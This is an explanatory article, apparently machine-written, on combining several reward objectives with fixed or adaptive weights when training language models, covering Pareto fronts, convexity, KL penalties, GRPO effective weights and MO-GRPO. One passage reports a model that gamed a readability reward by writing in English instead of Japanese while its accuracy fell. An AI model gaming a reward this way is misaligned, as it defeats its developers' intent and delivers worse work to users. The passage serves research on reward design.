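# Fixed and adaptive reward weights in multi-objective alignment: reachable trade-offs and the cost of adapting

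## What does it mean to combine several rewards with weights?

When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, it writes responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader may be a program that checks a final answer against the known one, or a second model that imitates human judgements. The algorithm needs one number per response, but developers usually care about more than one goal, such as making answers correct, concise and easy to follow. Training towards several goals together is called multi-objective alignment. The most common method is to score each goal separately, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results.

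Developers can set the weights before the run and keep them fixed (static weights), or use a rule that changes them during training (dynamic weighting). Whether changing them is worthwhile depends on what a weighted sum can and cannot do, which takes a few terms to explain.

### Reward vectors and weighted sums

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained models on mathematics problems with accuracy, conciseness and clarity as the three objectives. They used simple rules to score each response 0 or 1 on each objective. A correct, long-winded but clear solution received (1, 0, 1). This list of scores is called the reward vector, written r = (r₁, …, r_K) for K objectives.

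One vector describes one response, but the model (the "policy") is a probability distribution over responses, so we measure its quality by averages. The expected return on objective i, written Jᵢ, is the average score on that objective over the prompts and the responses the model would give to them. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the general definition of a return for each objective, which is the sum of rewards collected over a sequence of actions, usually with later rewards discounted. When the grader scores only the finished response, the sum has a single term and Jᵢ is the mean score.

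Linear scalarisation turns the vector into one number by a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

Hayes and colleagues assume that the weights are positive and add up to 1. Practitioners often ignore the second condition, but this doesn't affect the ranking of responses, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. The average of R over many responses equals w₁J₁ + … + w_K J_K, so weighting the scores of each response and then averaging gives the same result as averaging each score first and then weighting. This doesn't carry over to formulas that are not weighted sums, such as the product of the scores, because the average of the products need not equal the product of the averages.

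The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. In one experimental setting, Lu and colleagues put a weight of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.25 on each of the other objectives. With these weights, the correct but long-winded solution above scores 0.75, and a wrong answer that is short and clear, (0, 1, 1), scores 0.5. Their "efficiency-focused" setting put 0.25 on accuracy and 0.375 on each of the others, which lowers the long-winded solution's score to 0.625 and raises the wrong answer's to 0.75.

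### Dominance and the Pareto front

Two responses can be compared without weights if one dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Often neither dominates. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) as a simple example. The Pareto front is the set of achievable results that no other achievable result dominates, so improving on any of them in one objective means doing worse in another.

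Suppose that a model has only three possible responses to a prompt, with these scores for, say, accuracy and brevity:

A = (1, 0), B = (0.4, 0.4), C = (0, 1)

None of the three dominates another, so taken as single responses all of them lie on the front. Their weighted sums look like this:

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
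| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

B never ranks first, whatever the weights. Because the weights add up to 1, B always scores 0.4. A scores w₁ and C scores 1 − w₁, and the larger of those two is always at least 0.5. Yet a user who gets one response and wants at least a little of both qualities could reasonably prefer B.

A supported point is a point on the front that maximises some weighted sum. A and C are supported and B is not. Lu and colleagues describe a weighted sum as a flat surface (with two objectives, a straight line) that sweeps across the space of results at a tilt set by the weights. The winner is the last result it touches. B lies in a dent on the near side of the straight line from A to C, so at any tilt the sweeping line passes B before it has passed both A and C. Such a dent is a concave region of the front, and it lies inside the convex hull of the achievable results, which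 is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. A model that wrote A half the time and C the other half would average (0.5, 0.5) and beat B on both objectives, so it matters whether averages are the right measure, which the next section discusses.

Comparing two training methods means comparing two sets of results, and one front seldom beats another everywhere. Researchers therefore often reduce a front to its hypervolume, the volume of the space that its points dominate, measured from a reference point that is no better than any of them on any objective. With two objectives, this volume is an area. Take A and C with the reference point (−1, −1). A dominates a rectangle 2 wide and 1 high, and C dominates one 1 wide and 2 high, so each has area 2. They overlap in a square of area 1, so the hypervolume is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Adding B raises it to 3.16, because B dominates a 0.4 by 0.4 square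 that neither of the others covers. B therefore increases the hypervolume even though no weighted sum would select it. The hypervolume also depends heavily on the reference point. Measured from (0, 0), the rectangles of A and C have no area, and the total is only the 0.16 from B.

### From a score to a change in the model

Once the weighted sum has produced a single number R, training proceeds as it would with one reward. The aim is to raise the average of R. Nobody can compute that average over every possible response, so the algorithm works from samples. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the standard method, the policy gradient, from one identity: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This lets them write the direction of steepest improvement as an average over the model's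 own responses:

gradient of J = average of [ R × gradient of log p(response) ]

The gradient of log p is the direction to move the parameters to make that response more probable. In the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of his online textbook, Lambert describes the update as this direction multiplied by a measure of how good the response was. A positive measure makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

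If every response scores between 0.6 and 0.8, training on the raw reward raises the probability of all of them, and only the small differences between these increases distinguish better responses from worse ones. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is the response's reward minus a baseline. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response removes much of the noise in the gradient without changing its average.

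An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the baseline, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without it. For each prompt the model writes a group of G responses (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* run), and the advantage of response i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

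Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

If A, B and C form one group and the weights are equal, their rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and their advantages are 0.71, −1.41 and 0.71. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the advantages are 1.37, −0.39 and −0.98. B's advantage in this group is negative for any weights, because its reward is always 0.4 and the group mean is always 0.467. A different group can temporarily favour B. For example, under weights of 0.7 and 0.3, B has a positive advantage in a group with two copies of B and one of C, and the model continues to favour B until it happens to write A.

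When all the responses in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds no matter how many of the responses were wrong. In dynamic weighting, an objective is called saturated when nearly all sampled responses score alike on it. Dividing by the standard deviation also affects how much each weight actually counts, which a later section covers.

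Two restraints keep the model from changing too fast or too far. PPO and GRPO both clip the update, so that a response gains nothing more once its probability has moved beyond a set ratio. Many recipes also add a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before the reinforcement learning, and a coefficient β sets how strongly this drift is penalized. The usual PPO recipe subtracts the penalty from the reward, while *DeepSeekMath* puts it directly into the training loss, with β at 0.04. The penalty in effect makes closeness to the reference model another objective, with β as its weight. Recent recipes often omit the penalty. *Magistral* (2025), which describes the first reasoning model of the French company Mistral, drops it because the model diverges substantially anyway and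 the frozen copy uses compute. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a tool in the open-source training library TRL, gives β = 0 as the default.

### Three things called "dynamic"

Dynamic weighting here means changing the reward weights while the model trains. *SAW* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a model masters different objectives at different rates, so scores on an easy objective soon become mostly noise while the model can still learn much from a hard one. A rule that detects this can move weight from the easy objective to the hard one. Training produces one model with one trade-off, and its users never see the reward weights.

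Other researchers train a model that takes the weights as an input, so that a user can ask for more brevity today and less tomorrow. *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this design with keeping a separate policy for every weight vector. Hayes and colleagues describe a "dynamic utility function" scenario, in which the user's preferences change over time. A system that counts as dynamic in this sense can still count as static for Lu and colleagues, who classify most of these steerable language models that way because the training reward for any given weights is still a fixed weighted sum.

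The weights can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) contains instructions for writing the grading criteria of individual prompts. For tasks that transform an existing text, faithfulness and coverage of the key information get high weights, and conciseness gets a medium or low one. *Thomson* (2026) grades research reports against a list of items and weights each item by whether it is "helpful" or "required". Such weights are tailored to the task but can stay fixed throughout training.

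### Why a fixed sum is the default

Rewards are combined in a weighted sum mostly because it is convenient. A single number ranks all policies from worst to best, so any algorithm that handles one reward can handle a weighted sum unchanged. The TRL trainer already supports this by accepting several reward functions with a weight for each and adding them up. Fixed weights also need no computation to update, whereas *SAW* notes that some adaptive rules need several additional forward and backward passes through the model at every training step.

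*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) trains a model to answer questions in one language from evidence in English, with one reward for using the right language and two for the grounding and correctness of the answer. All three range from 0 to 1, so their scales are comparable. The developers began with weights of (1, 1, 1), then lowered the language weight to keep that term from dominating early training at the expense of the evidence. They used (0.5, 1, 1) for all their experiments. With these weights, the three rewards give 2 points to a perfectly grounded and correct answer in the wrong language, and 0.5 to an answer in the right language that is neither grounded nor correct. A length score is also added to the sum, outside the three weights. It stays at 1 up to 3,500 characters and falls beyond that, so it is constant among shorter answers and a group baseline would cancel it.

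Some training recipes add conditions to the weighted sum. *Magistral* gives 0.1 for correct formatting, a further 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for consistent language, and subtracts up to 0.1 for excessive length, but a response that breaks the format gets 0 and is not graded further. In a plain weighted sum, a correct answer in the wrong format would still earn 0.9.

Hayes and colleagues criticise the way designers usually set weights, which is to pick a reward, train, look at the behaviour, and adjust until the result is acceptable. They argue that designers who do this are working partly blind, because they never see the trade-offs that untried weights would have produced and because doubling the weight on an objective does not double the outcome. They also object that it leaves engineers to decide preferences that should be decided by the people who will live with the result. Their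 evidence includes two studies on controlling a wet clutch so that it engages both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used one scalar reward and got acceptable behaviour. The later one tried several ways of combining the two objectives, with various settings for each, and some of the resulting controllers were better than any from the earlier study.

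## Which trade-offs can fixed weights reach?

An engineer who adjusts weights by trial and error can only find results that some weights select. In the three-response example, with A = (1, 0), B = (0.4, 0.4) and C = (0, 1), no weights select B, so the engineer will never find it this way. Researchers have long considered this a fundamental defect of weighted sums. Whether it affects a language model depends on whether we look at single responses or at averages over many, because a model can sometimes write A and sometimes C.

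### Why a weighted sum misses a dent

The flat surface that sweeps across the space of results is a hyperplane. In its last position, it just touches the achievable set, with the whole set on one side, and is called a supporting hyperplane. A result can maximize a weighted sum only if some supporting hyperplane touches the set at that result.

No supporting hyperplane touches a point in a dent. Suppose that P lies in a dent between Q and R, so that some point on the straight line from Q to R is better than P on every objective. Write that point as λQ + (1 − λ)R, with λ between 0 and 1, and write w·P for the weighted sum of P. Then, for any weights that are not negative and not all zero,

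w·P < λ(w·Q) + (1 − λ)(w·R) ≤ max(w·Q, w·R)

The first step holds because the point on the line beats P on every objective. The second holds because an average of two numbers cannot exceed the larger one. So whatever the weights, at least one of Q and R beats P. The same argument applies to B, because the point halfway between A and C, (0.5, 0.5), beats it on both objectives. With more objectives, the point that beats P may be a mixture of three or more points, and the same steps apply.

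The converse holds if the achievable set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Every point on the Pareto front then maximizes the weighted sum of rewards for some weights. For any point P on the front, the points that beat P on every objective fill a quadrant with its corner at P. This quadrant doesn't overlap the achievable set, and a hyperplane can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. The hyperplane's coefficients give the weights, which can't be negative because the quadrant extends without limit in every positive direction.

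In *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) gave a geometrical argument of this kind for engineering design problems and described the limitation as already well known. They also explained a second difficulty, which affects convex fronts too. Evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced results, because each weight vector selects the point where the front's slope matches the weights. Where the front is nearly straight, its slope hardly changes, so a tiny change in the weights moves the result a long way along it.

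When a weight is zero, a response can tie with one that dominates it. Under the weights (1, 0), for example, a response scoring (1, 0) ties with one scoring (1, 0.5). *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) separates the two cases by defining a policy as weakly Pareto optimal when no other policy improves on all objectives at once. Strictly positive weights rule out such ties.

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the best weighted sum any policy can achieve is a convex, piecewise-linear function of the weights. In the three-response example, the graph of this function is a V with its lowest point at equal weights. C is optimal on the left arm and A on the right, so most changes to the weights leave the optimal response the same, but a small change across the middle replaces one extreme with the other.

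Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues brought the criticism into reinforcement learning in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008). They argued that systems should produce a set of solutions that approximates the Pareto front, and built three benchmark problems with known fronts to support this.

Failing to reach a trade-off matters only if some user would have chosen it. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) object to papers that assume the Pareto front is the goal. They instead derive the set of policies worth finding from the function users will eventually use to judge a policy. If that function is a weighted sum of the objectives, no user would prefer a point in a concave part of the front. If it is non-linear, the policies worth finding also depend on whether a policy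 may choose actions at random.

### An experiment with known trade-offs

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tests the geometrical argument on two small simulated worlds. In the first, a version of the Deep Sea Treasure benchmark, a submarine looks for treasure and loses a point for every step it takes. More valuable treasures lie further away. The true front has ten points and is concave throughout.

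Shah and Jeewa compared three algorithms. Two were versions of Q-learning, which estimates the future return of every action in every state and takes the action that looks best. One version combined the objectives in a weighted sum, and the other used a Chebyshev score, based on the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. Each version needed a separate run for every weight setting, so they trained each with 11 settings, spaced 0.1 apart, for 400,000 time steps per setting. The third algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, keeps a set of undominated returns for each action and needs no weights. All results are averages over ten random seeds.

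| | Linear | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning | True front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points found | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Hypervolume | 777.66 | 779.28 | 801.82 | 801.84 |

The weighted sum found only the two ends of the front, the nearest and most distant treasures, as the geometry predicts. It missed the other eight of the ten trade-offs, but this hardly shows in the hypervolume, which is only 3% below the maximum. The reference point of (0, −50) is so far away that the two ends alone dominate nearly all of the space.

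The Chebyshev score did little better, although it can in principle reach points in a dent. It did worse than the weighted sum in the second world, Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of object. Shah and Jeewa trained each method with 64 weight settings. The weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.38, against 49 for Chebyshev, and found more solutions (14 against 11 in the paper's text, 12 against 9 in its results table). Four-Room had too many states for Pareto Q-learning. Its true front is unknown, so we can't measure how much either weighted method missed. The result does suggest that what a method finds depends on more than the shape of the front. Both weighted methods also lost good solutions during training that they had found earlier.

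The submarine experiment can be read differently if we care about average returns. The two policies that the weighted sum found have discounted returns of (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64). If the submarine tosses a coin before each voyage to choose between them, its average return is about (9.8, −4.8). This dominates (6.78, −7.46), the one point that Pareto Q-learning missed. Other odds give averages that dominate the rest of the points inside the dent. So the weighted sum had already found the policies needed for the best possible averages, but it had no way to mix them.

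### Why random choice fills the dents

The coin toss is an example of a general theorem. If a policy may choose its actions at random, the set of achievable expected returns is convex, meaning it has no dents. The proof has four steps and uses the policy's occupancy measure, which records how the policy spends its time. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) defines this measure for problems with finitely many states and actions.

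1. For each state s and action a, let μ(s, a) be the share of steps on which the policy is in s and takes a, with later steps discounted. The shares are never negative and add up to 1.
2. The expected return is linear in these shares. With discount factor γ, it is Jᵢ = (1/(1 − γ)) × the sum over s and a of μ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a).
3. The shares must balance. The total share of a state equals (1 − γ) times the probability of starting there, plus γ times the flow into it from all states. Conversely, any non-negative shares that balance belong to some policy, namely the one that takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) divided by the total share of s.
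4. The balance equations are linear, so a mixture of two balanced sets of shares also balances. By step 3 a policy exists that has the mixed shares, and by step 2 its return is the same mixture of the two original returns. The straight line between any two achievable returns is therefore achievable.

When a grader scores only a language model's finished responses, the expected return for a prompt is the average of the responses' score vectors, weighted by each response's probability. The probabilities can take any values that add up to 1, so the achievable averages fill the convex hull of the score vectors. In the example, the Pareto front of these averages is the straight line from A to C, and B lies below it.

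Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) show in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that every Pareto-optimal expected return is optimal for some weighted sum with non-negative weights, because the set of achievable returns is convex. They trace the occupancy argument for convexity to older work on constrained decision problems, and give a second proof by showing that small changes to a policy can move its return in any direction unless the policy is already optimal for some weights. They name papers by Vamplew and colleagues, Roijers and colleagues, and Hayes and colleagues as sources of the contrary belief that achievable returns form irregular shapes that weighted sums cannot cover.

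Their worked example has two states and two actions. The first state gives rewards of (1, 5) or (5, 1) depending on the action, and the second gives (10, 1) or (5, 2). Whatever the action, the system stays in its current state with probability one half, and the discount factor is 0.5. Starting from the first state, the four deterministic policies have returns of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (10, 2.5) and (12.5, 2). None of these dominates another, but (10, 2.5) lies below the line between (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2), so it is not optimal for any weights. This gap below the line exists only when randomised policies are excluded. For example, a policy that always takes the first action in the second state, and takes it with probability 5/12 in the first state, has a return of (10, 4.5), which is on the line.

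The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but an engineer can't use them to steer towards a chosen point. In this example, any first weight below 1/6 selects (4, 8.5), any between 1/6 and 1/2 selects (6.5, 8), and any above 1/2 selects (12.5, 2). The random policy with (10, 4.5) is optimal only when the weights are exactly equal, and it then ties with every other policy on the line from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2). Lu, Herman and Yu conclude that almost all weights lead to a corner, that the slightest error in the exact weights does too, and that even the exact weights leave the algorithm with an arbitrary choice along the edge.

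Mixing trained policies avoids this problem. Hayes and colleagues point out that, when there are finitely many deterministic policies, a finite set of them contains an optimal policy for every possible weighted sum, and mixtures of the policies in this set give every policy needed for the full front. For example, a developer with one accurate model and one brief model could send each request to one of them at random and directly set the probability of choosing each model.

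### When the dents come back

The theorem needs all random policies to be available and average returns to be the right measure. It can fail if either condition does.

Many algorithms produce deterministic policies, which never randomise. Roijers and colleagues note that a problem with a single reward that adds up over time always has a deterministic optimal policy. A weighted sum turns several objectives into such a problem, so standard methods don't need to search for random policies. Language models sample their responses during training, but a developer can later switch to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Suppose that each response in the example is a single token and that, after training, A has probability 0.6 and C has probability 0.4. Sampling gives an average of (0.6, 0.4), while greedy decoding gives (1, 0) every time.

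The second way to lose convexity is to restrict the policies, for example to those a particular neural network can express. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (Shu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) uses weighted sums to train simulated robots, partly because of the convexity theorem. Its networks draw each movement from a normal distribution. A single normal distribution cannot put half its probability on each of two very different movements and none in between, so the network may not be able to represent a mixture of two good policies. Lu, Herman and Yu's proof covers the set of all random policies in a finite problem, and Shu and colleagues assume that the result also holds for their limited network.

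This restriction is less severe for language models, because they choose among tokens and can easily split their probability between two very different ways to begin a response. Still, one set of parameters serves all prompts, and nothing guarantees that a network can reproduce an arbitrary mixture of two trained models. A limit on the KL divergence from the reference model does not rule out any mixture of two policies that each satisfy it, because the mixture's divergence is at most the weighted average of theirs.

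The third case is a user for whom the average is the wrong measure. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) separates two ways of applying a utility function u, which turns several scores into one measure of satisfaction. One can average the outcomes first and then apply u, or apply u to each outcome and then average. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but for the product of the two scores it reverses the ranking:

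| Policy | Utility of the average | Average of the utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Half A, half C | 0.25 | 0 |

An operator who needs a service to be accurate and brief on average should choose the mixture. A user who receives only one response, and can't use one that fails completely on accuracy or brevity, should get B. No mixture of A and C can help that user, because every response in it has a product of zero. The same applies to safety if one seriously harmful response outweighs many harmless ones.

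The developer can reach B without changing weights during training by using the product of each response's scores as its reward. Training otherwise works as usual, since each response still gets a single number. The trainer then maximises the average utility, which is highest for B. *Magistral* uses a similar rule, giving a badly formatted response 0 regardless of its answer. According to Shu and colleagues, one reason researchers avoid non-linear formulas in robot control is that standard algorithms rely on returns being a sum of rewards from separate steps, and a product of two such sums cannot be split up by step. A grader that scores only the finished response avoids this problem because there is only one reward to transform.

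### What the KL penalty changes

So far the model could move to whatever maximised its reward. A KL penalty for drifting from the reference model alters what the weights do. For one prompt, the objective is

average of w·r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ ref)

where π(y) is the model's probability of writing response y, ref(y) is the reference model's, and the average is over responses drawn from π. To find the best π, define a new distribution

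q(y) = ref(y) × exp(w·r(y)/β) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives w·r(y) = β log(q(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms in ref cancel and leave

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ q)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals q. So the unique optimum is q, the reference distribution reweighted by the exponential of the weighted reward. Kubo and colleagues reach the same form for multi-step problems, with an estimate of the future return replacing the immediate reward.

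A reference model that writes A, B and C equally often averages (0.47, 0.47) before any training, which is already better on both objectives than always writing B. For this reference model, the next table gives the average scores at the optimum for several weights and penalty strengths.

| First weight | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | (0.47, 0.47) | (0.48, 0.48) | (0.50, 0.50) |
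| 0.55 | (0.49, 0.45) | (0.68, 0.29) | (0.99, 0.01) |
| 0.60 | (0.50, 0.43) | (0.83, 0.15) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 0.70 | (0.54, 0.40) | (0.95, 0.04) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 1.00 | (0.64, 0.31) | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 0.00) |

With β at 0.1 and equal weights, the model writes A and C 42% of the time each and B 16% of the time. Fixed weights can therefore reach a balanced average that dominates B, although B itself never ranks first. As the first weight rises, the result moves smoothly but unevenly towards A. The first 0.1 of extra weight closes about two thirds of the gap to full accuracy, as one would expect from Das and Dennis's account of nearly straight fronts.

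With β at 0.02, increasing the first weight from 0.50 to 0.55 moves the result from an even mixture to almost entirely A. The odds of A against C are the reference odds multiplied by exp((w₁ − w₂)/β). Shifting 0.05 from one weight to the other changes w₁ − w₂ by 0.1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7 when β is 0.1 and by about 148 when it is 0.02. To get an average accuracy between 0.6 and 0.9 at the lower β, the engineer must set the first weight between roughly 0.504 and 0.522. A search in steps of 0.1, like the one in Shah and Jeewa's experiment, would skip this range.

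A stronger penalty makes the weights easier to use but limits what they can achieve. At β = 1, even putting all the weight on accuracy raises it only to 0.64. Lu, Herman and Yu found the same tension in simulated robots. They add a bonus for randomness to the reward, which has the same effect as a KL penalty towards a uniform reference, and prove that the optimum then changes continuously with the weights. On four robot tasks, with five seeds each, this method learned faster and more steadily than earlier algorithms based on weighted sums. On one task, they found that increasing the bonus made training more stable, but final performance fell at the largest of the four settings. They used only weights fairly close to equal, so the experiment gives little evidence about the ends of the front.

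Kubo and colleagues criticise the method because its bonus changes the problem. They also report that its solutions cluster in part of the Pareto front. They penalise distance from the previous policy instead of from a fixed reference, which slows each step without moving the final optimum. They also replace the weighted sum with a smoothed Chebyshev score so that each weight vector has a single target.

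The formula also implies that only the ratio of the weights to β matters, so multiplying all the weights by 5 has the same effect as cutting β from 0.1 to 0.02. With a penalty, the overall size of the weights therefore determines how sharply the model responds to them, at least for an algorithm that optimises this objective as written. Equal weights don't guarantee a balanced result. If the reference model writes A nine times as often as C, equal weights leave the odds at nine to one, because the weighted sum is the same for both. Making A and C equally likely takes a first weight of about 0.39 at β = 0.1, or about 0.48 at β = 0.02.

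### Do fixed weights "provably fail"?

Papers on language models sometimes state that fixed weights provably fail on fronts that are not convex, and Lu, Wang and colleagues rely on the concavity argument in their 2025 paper on dynamic weighting. The claim is correct as geometry, and it applies to a model that must commit to one response and to a user whose utility depends on each response separately. It does not apply to the average scores of a model that is free to randomise, and these papers usually report averages, such as accuracy over a test set or mean response length. For a network that can express only some policies, the convexity theorem gives no guarantee, but the hyperplane argument does not prove failure either. Proving failure would first require showing that the front of the network's achievable averages is not convex.

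For average scores, engineers are more likely to find that fixed weights give only coarse control over the trade-off. Long stretches of the front are nearly straight, so most weights lead to one of its ends, and the weights that give intermediate trade-offs fall in a narrow range that depends on β and the reference model. Recipes that set β to zero lose all the smoothing it provides, although a run that stops early can still end between the two extremes.

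The three-response example probably exaggerates the problem, because it has only one prompt. Suppose that half of all prompts offer A and C as before, and the other half offer (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), so that the brief response loses less accuracy. The accurate response has the higher weighted sum when the first weight is above 1/2 on the first kind of prompt, and above 2/3 on the second. Anywhere between those values, the model answers the first kind accurately and the second kind briefly, for an average of (0.75, 0.5). It reaches this compromise without randomness or exact weights. Fixed weights can reach more of these intermediate results when prompts differ more in how much accuracy a brief response loses.

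A dent in a plot of trained models is therefore weak evidence that weighted sums have missed a useful trade-off. Each point is usually an average from one training run, and it can fall in a dent because the run was short, unstable or badly tuned. One can test this by sending each test prompt at random to one of the two models on either side of the dent. If this mixture has a higher average reward on every objective than the model in the dent, a user who cares about averages has no reason to prefer that model.

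## Do fixed weights keep the same influence during training?

How much an objective affects training depends on the spread of its scores as well as the weight set before the run. GRPO learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, so an objective contributes nothing when all the responses score the same on it, however large its weight. As the model improves, the spread of scores on each objective changes, and so does the objective's influence.

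### The effective weight of an objective

For one prompt, the GRPO advantage of a response with weighted sum R splits by objective:

A = [w₁(r₁ − mean r₁) + … + w_K(r_K − mean r_K)] / std(R)

The variance of R splits in the same way, because it is the covariance of R with itself:

Var(R) = w₁Cov(r₁, R) + … + w_K Cov(r_K, R)

Dividing by Var(R) gives shares that add up to 1. The share of objective k is its effective weight:

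e_k = w_k Cov(r_k, R) / Var(R)

If the objectives vary independently, Cov(r_k, R) is just w_k Var(r_k), so the effective weight is proportional to w_k² Var(r_k).

A pass/fail reward with pass rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. With two independent pass/fail rewards and equal nominal weights, the effective weights are:

| Pass rates | Variances | Effective weights |
|---|---|---|
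| 0.50 and 0.95 | 0.2500 and 0.0475 | 84% and 16% |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.0099 and 0.0475 | 17% and 83% |
| 0.01 and 0.50 | 0.0099 and 0.2500 | 4% and 96% |

By the second row, the model has nearly mastered the first objective, and most of the influence has passed to the other, although the weights have not changed. So influence already shifts away from a saturated reward under fixed weights, but it does not always shift to the objective with the most left to learn. In the third row, the first objective is so hard that the model almost never succeeds at it, and that objective has almost no influence.

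The relevant variance is within a group. For example, a model that always solves half its prompts and never solves the other half has a pass rate of 0.5, but its correctness scores don't vary within any group.

An effective weight can also be negative. Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, one response in ten is brief, and every brief response is wrong. With weights of 1 on accuracy and 0.25 on brevity, a brief response receives a reward of 0.25, while the average response receives 0.525. GRPO therefore makes brief responses less likely, and brevity's effective weight is about −3% even though its assigned weight is positive.

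Dividing by std(R) scales every objective in a group by the same factor, so it keeps the effective weights within the group the same but changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose all four responses to a hard prompt are wrong and only one has the right format. The well-formatted response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether the format weight is 1 or 0.01, because the weight cancels between the numerator and the denominator. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this cancellation in agents that receive a small extra reward at each step. When every attempt at a task fails, the extra reward can dominate the advantage even though its coefficient keeps it a minor part of the total return.

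### Reward scales and MO-GRPO

A reward's effective weight depends on its range as well as its pass rate. If the first reward in the table's top row gave −3 or 3 instead of 0 or 1, its variance would be 9 and its effective weight would rise from 84% to 99.5%.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed how this can make a model fail at its task. They derived the correlation between each reward and the GRPO advantage, which is larger for rewards with more variance. Multiplying this correlation by std(w_k r_k)/std(R) gives the reward's effective weight. They then trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, scored accuracy, and the other scored readability and varied more. Under GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English. Its readability score rose from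 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60.

Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them up:

A = (r₁ − mean r₁)/std(r₁) + … + (r_K − mean r_K)/std(r_K)

If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each then has the same correlation with the advantage, 1/√K in large groups. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the advantage. With MO-GRPO, the Llama model scored 0.66 on accuracy and 0.69 on readability. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, preferred its translations to those of the untrained model 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO.

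Ichihara and colleagues also tested MO-GRPO on a simpler problem with 50 possible actions and three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three.

Two of their further experiments suggest that the main problem was badly specified rewards. In translation from English into Chinese, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs were in a language other than Chinese after training with GRPO, compared with 5.6% with MO-GRPO. When they added a large penalty for such outputs, the rates fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and the judge preferred the two methods to the untrained model at similar rates, 71.5% and 74.0% respectively. They also tried estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and keeping these values fixed, which amounts to choosing better static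 weights. This prevented the same failure, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They concluded that a reasonable reward scale matters more than normalising within each group, but warned that fixed statistics can be wrong for new kinds of text.

Giving rewards equal influence is not always useful. On a general instruction-following task, Ichihara and colleagues combined a quality score that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed a Qwen model's scores, with quality moving from 5.55 to 5.51 and the length score from 0.42 to 0.44. They consider this the right outcome for two conflicting objectives. But a developer who would accept a lower length score for higher quality would have to add unequal weights, which they did not test.

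### GDPO and the collapse of reward combinations

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) arrived at almost the same formula while addressing a different problem. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, also normalises each reward separately. It then applies the developer's weights, adds up the results and normalises the total again over the whole batch of prompts. This last step scales every objective by the same factor, so it does not affect their relative influence, but some runs failed to converge without it.

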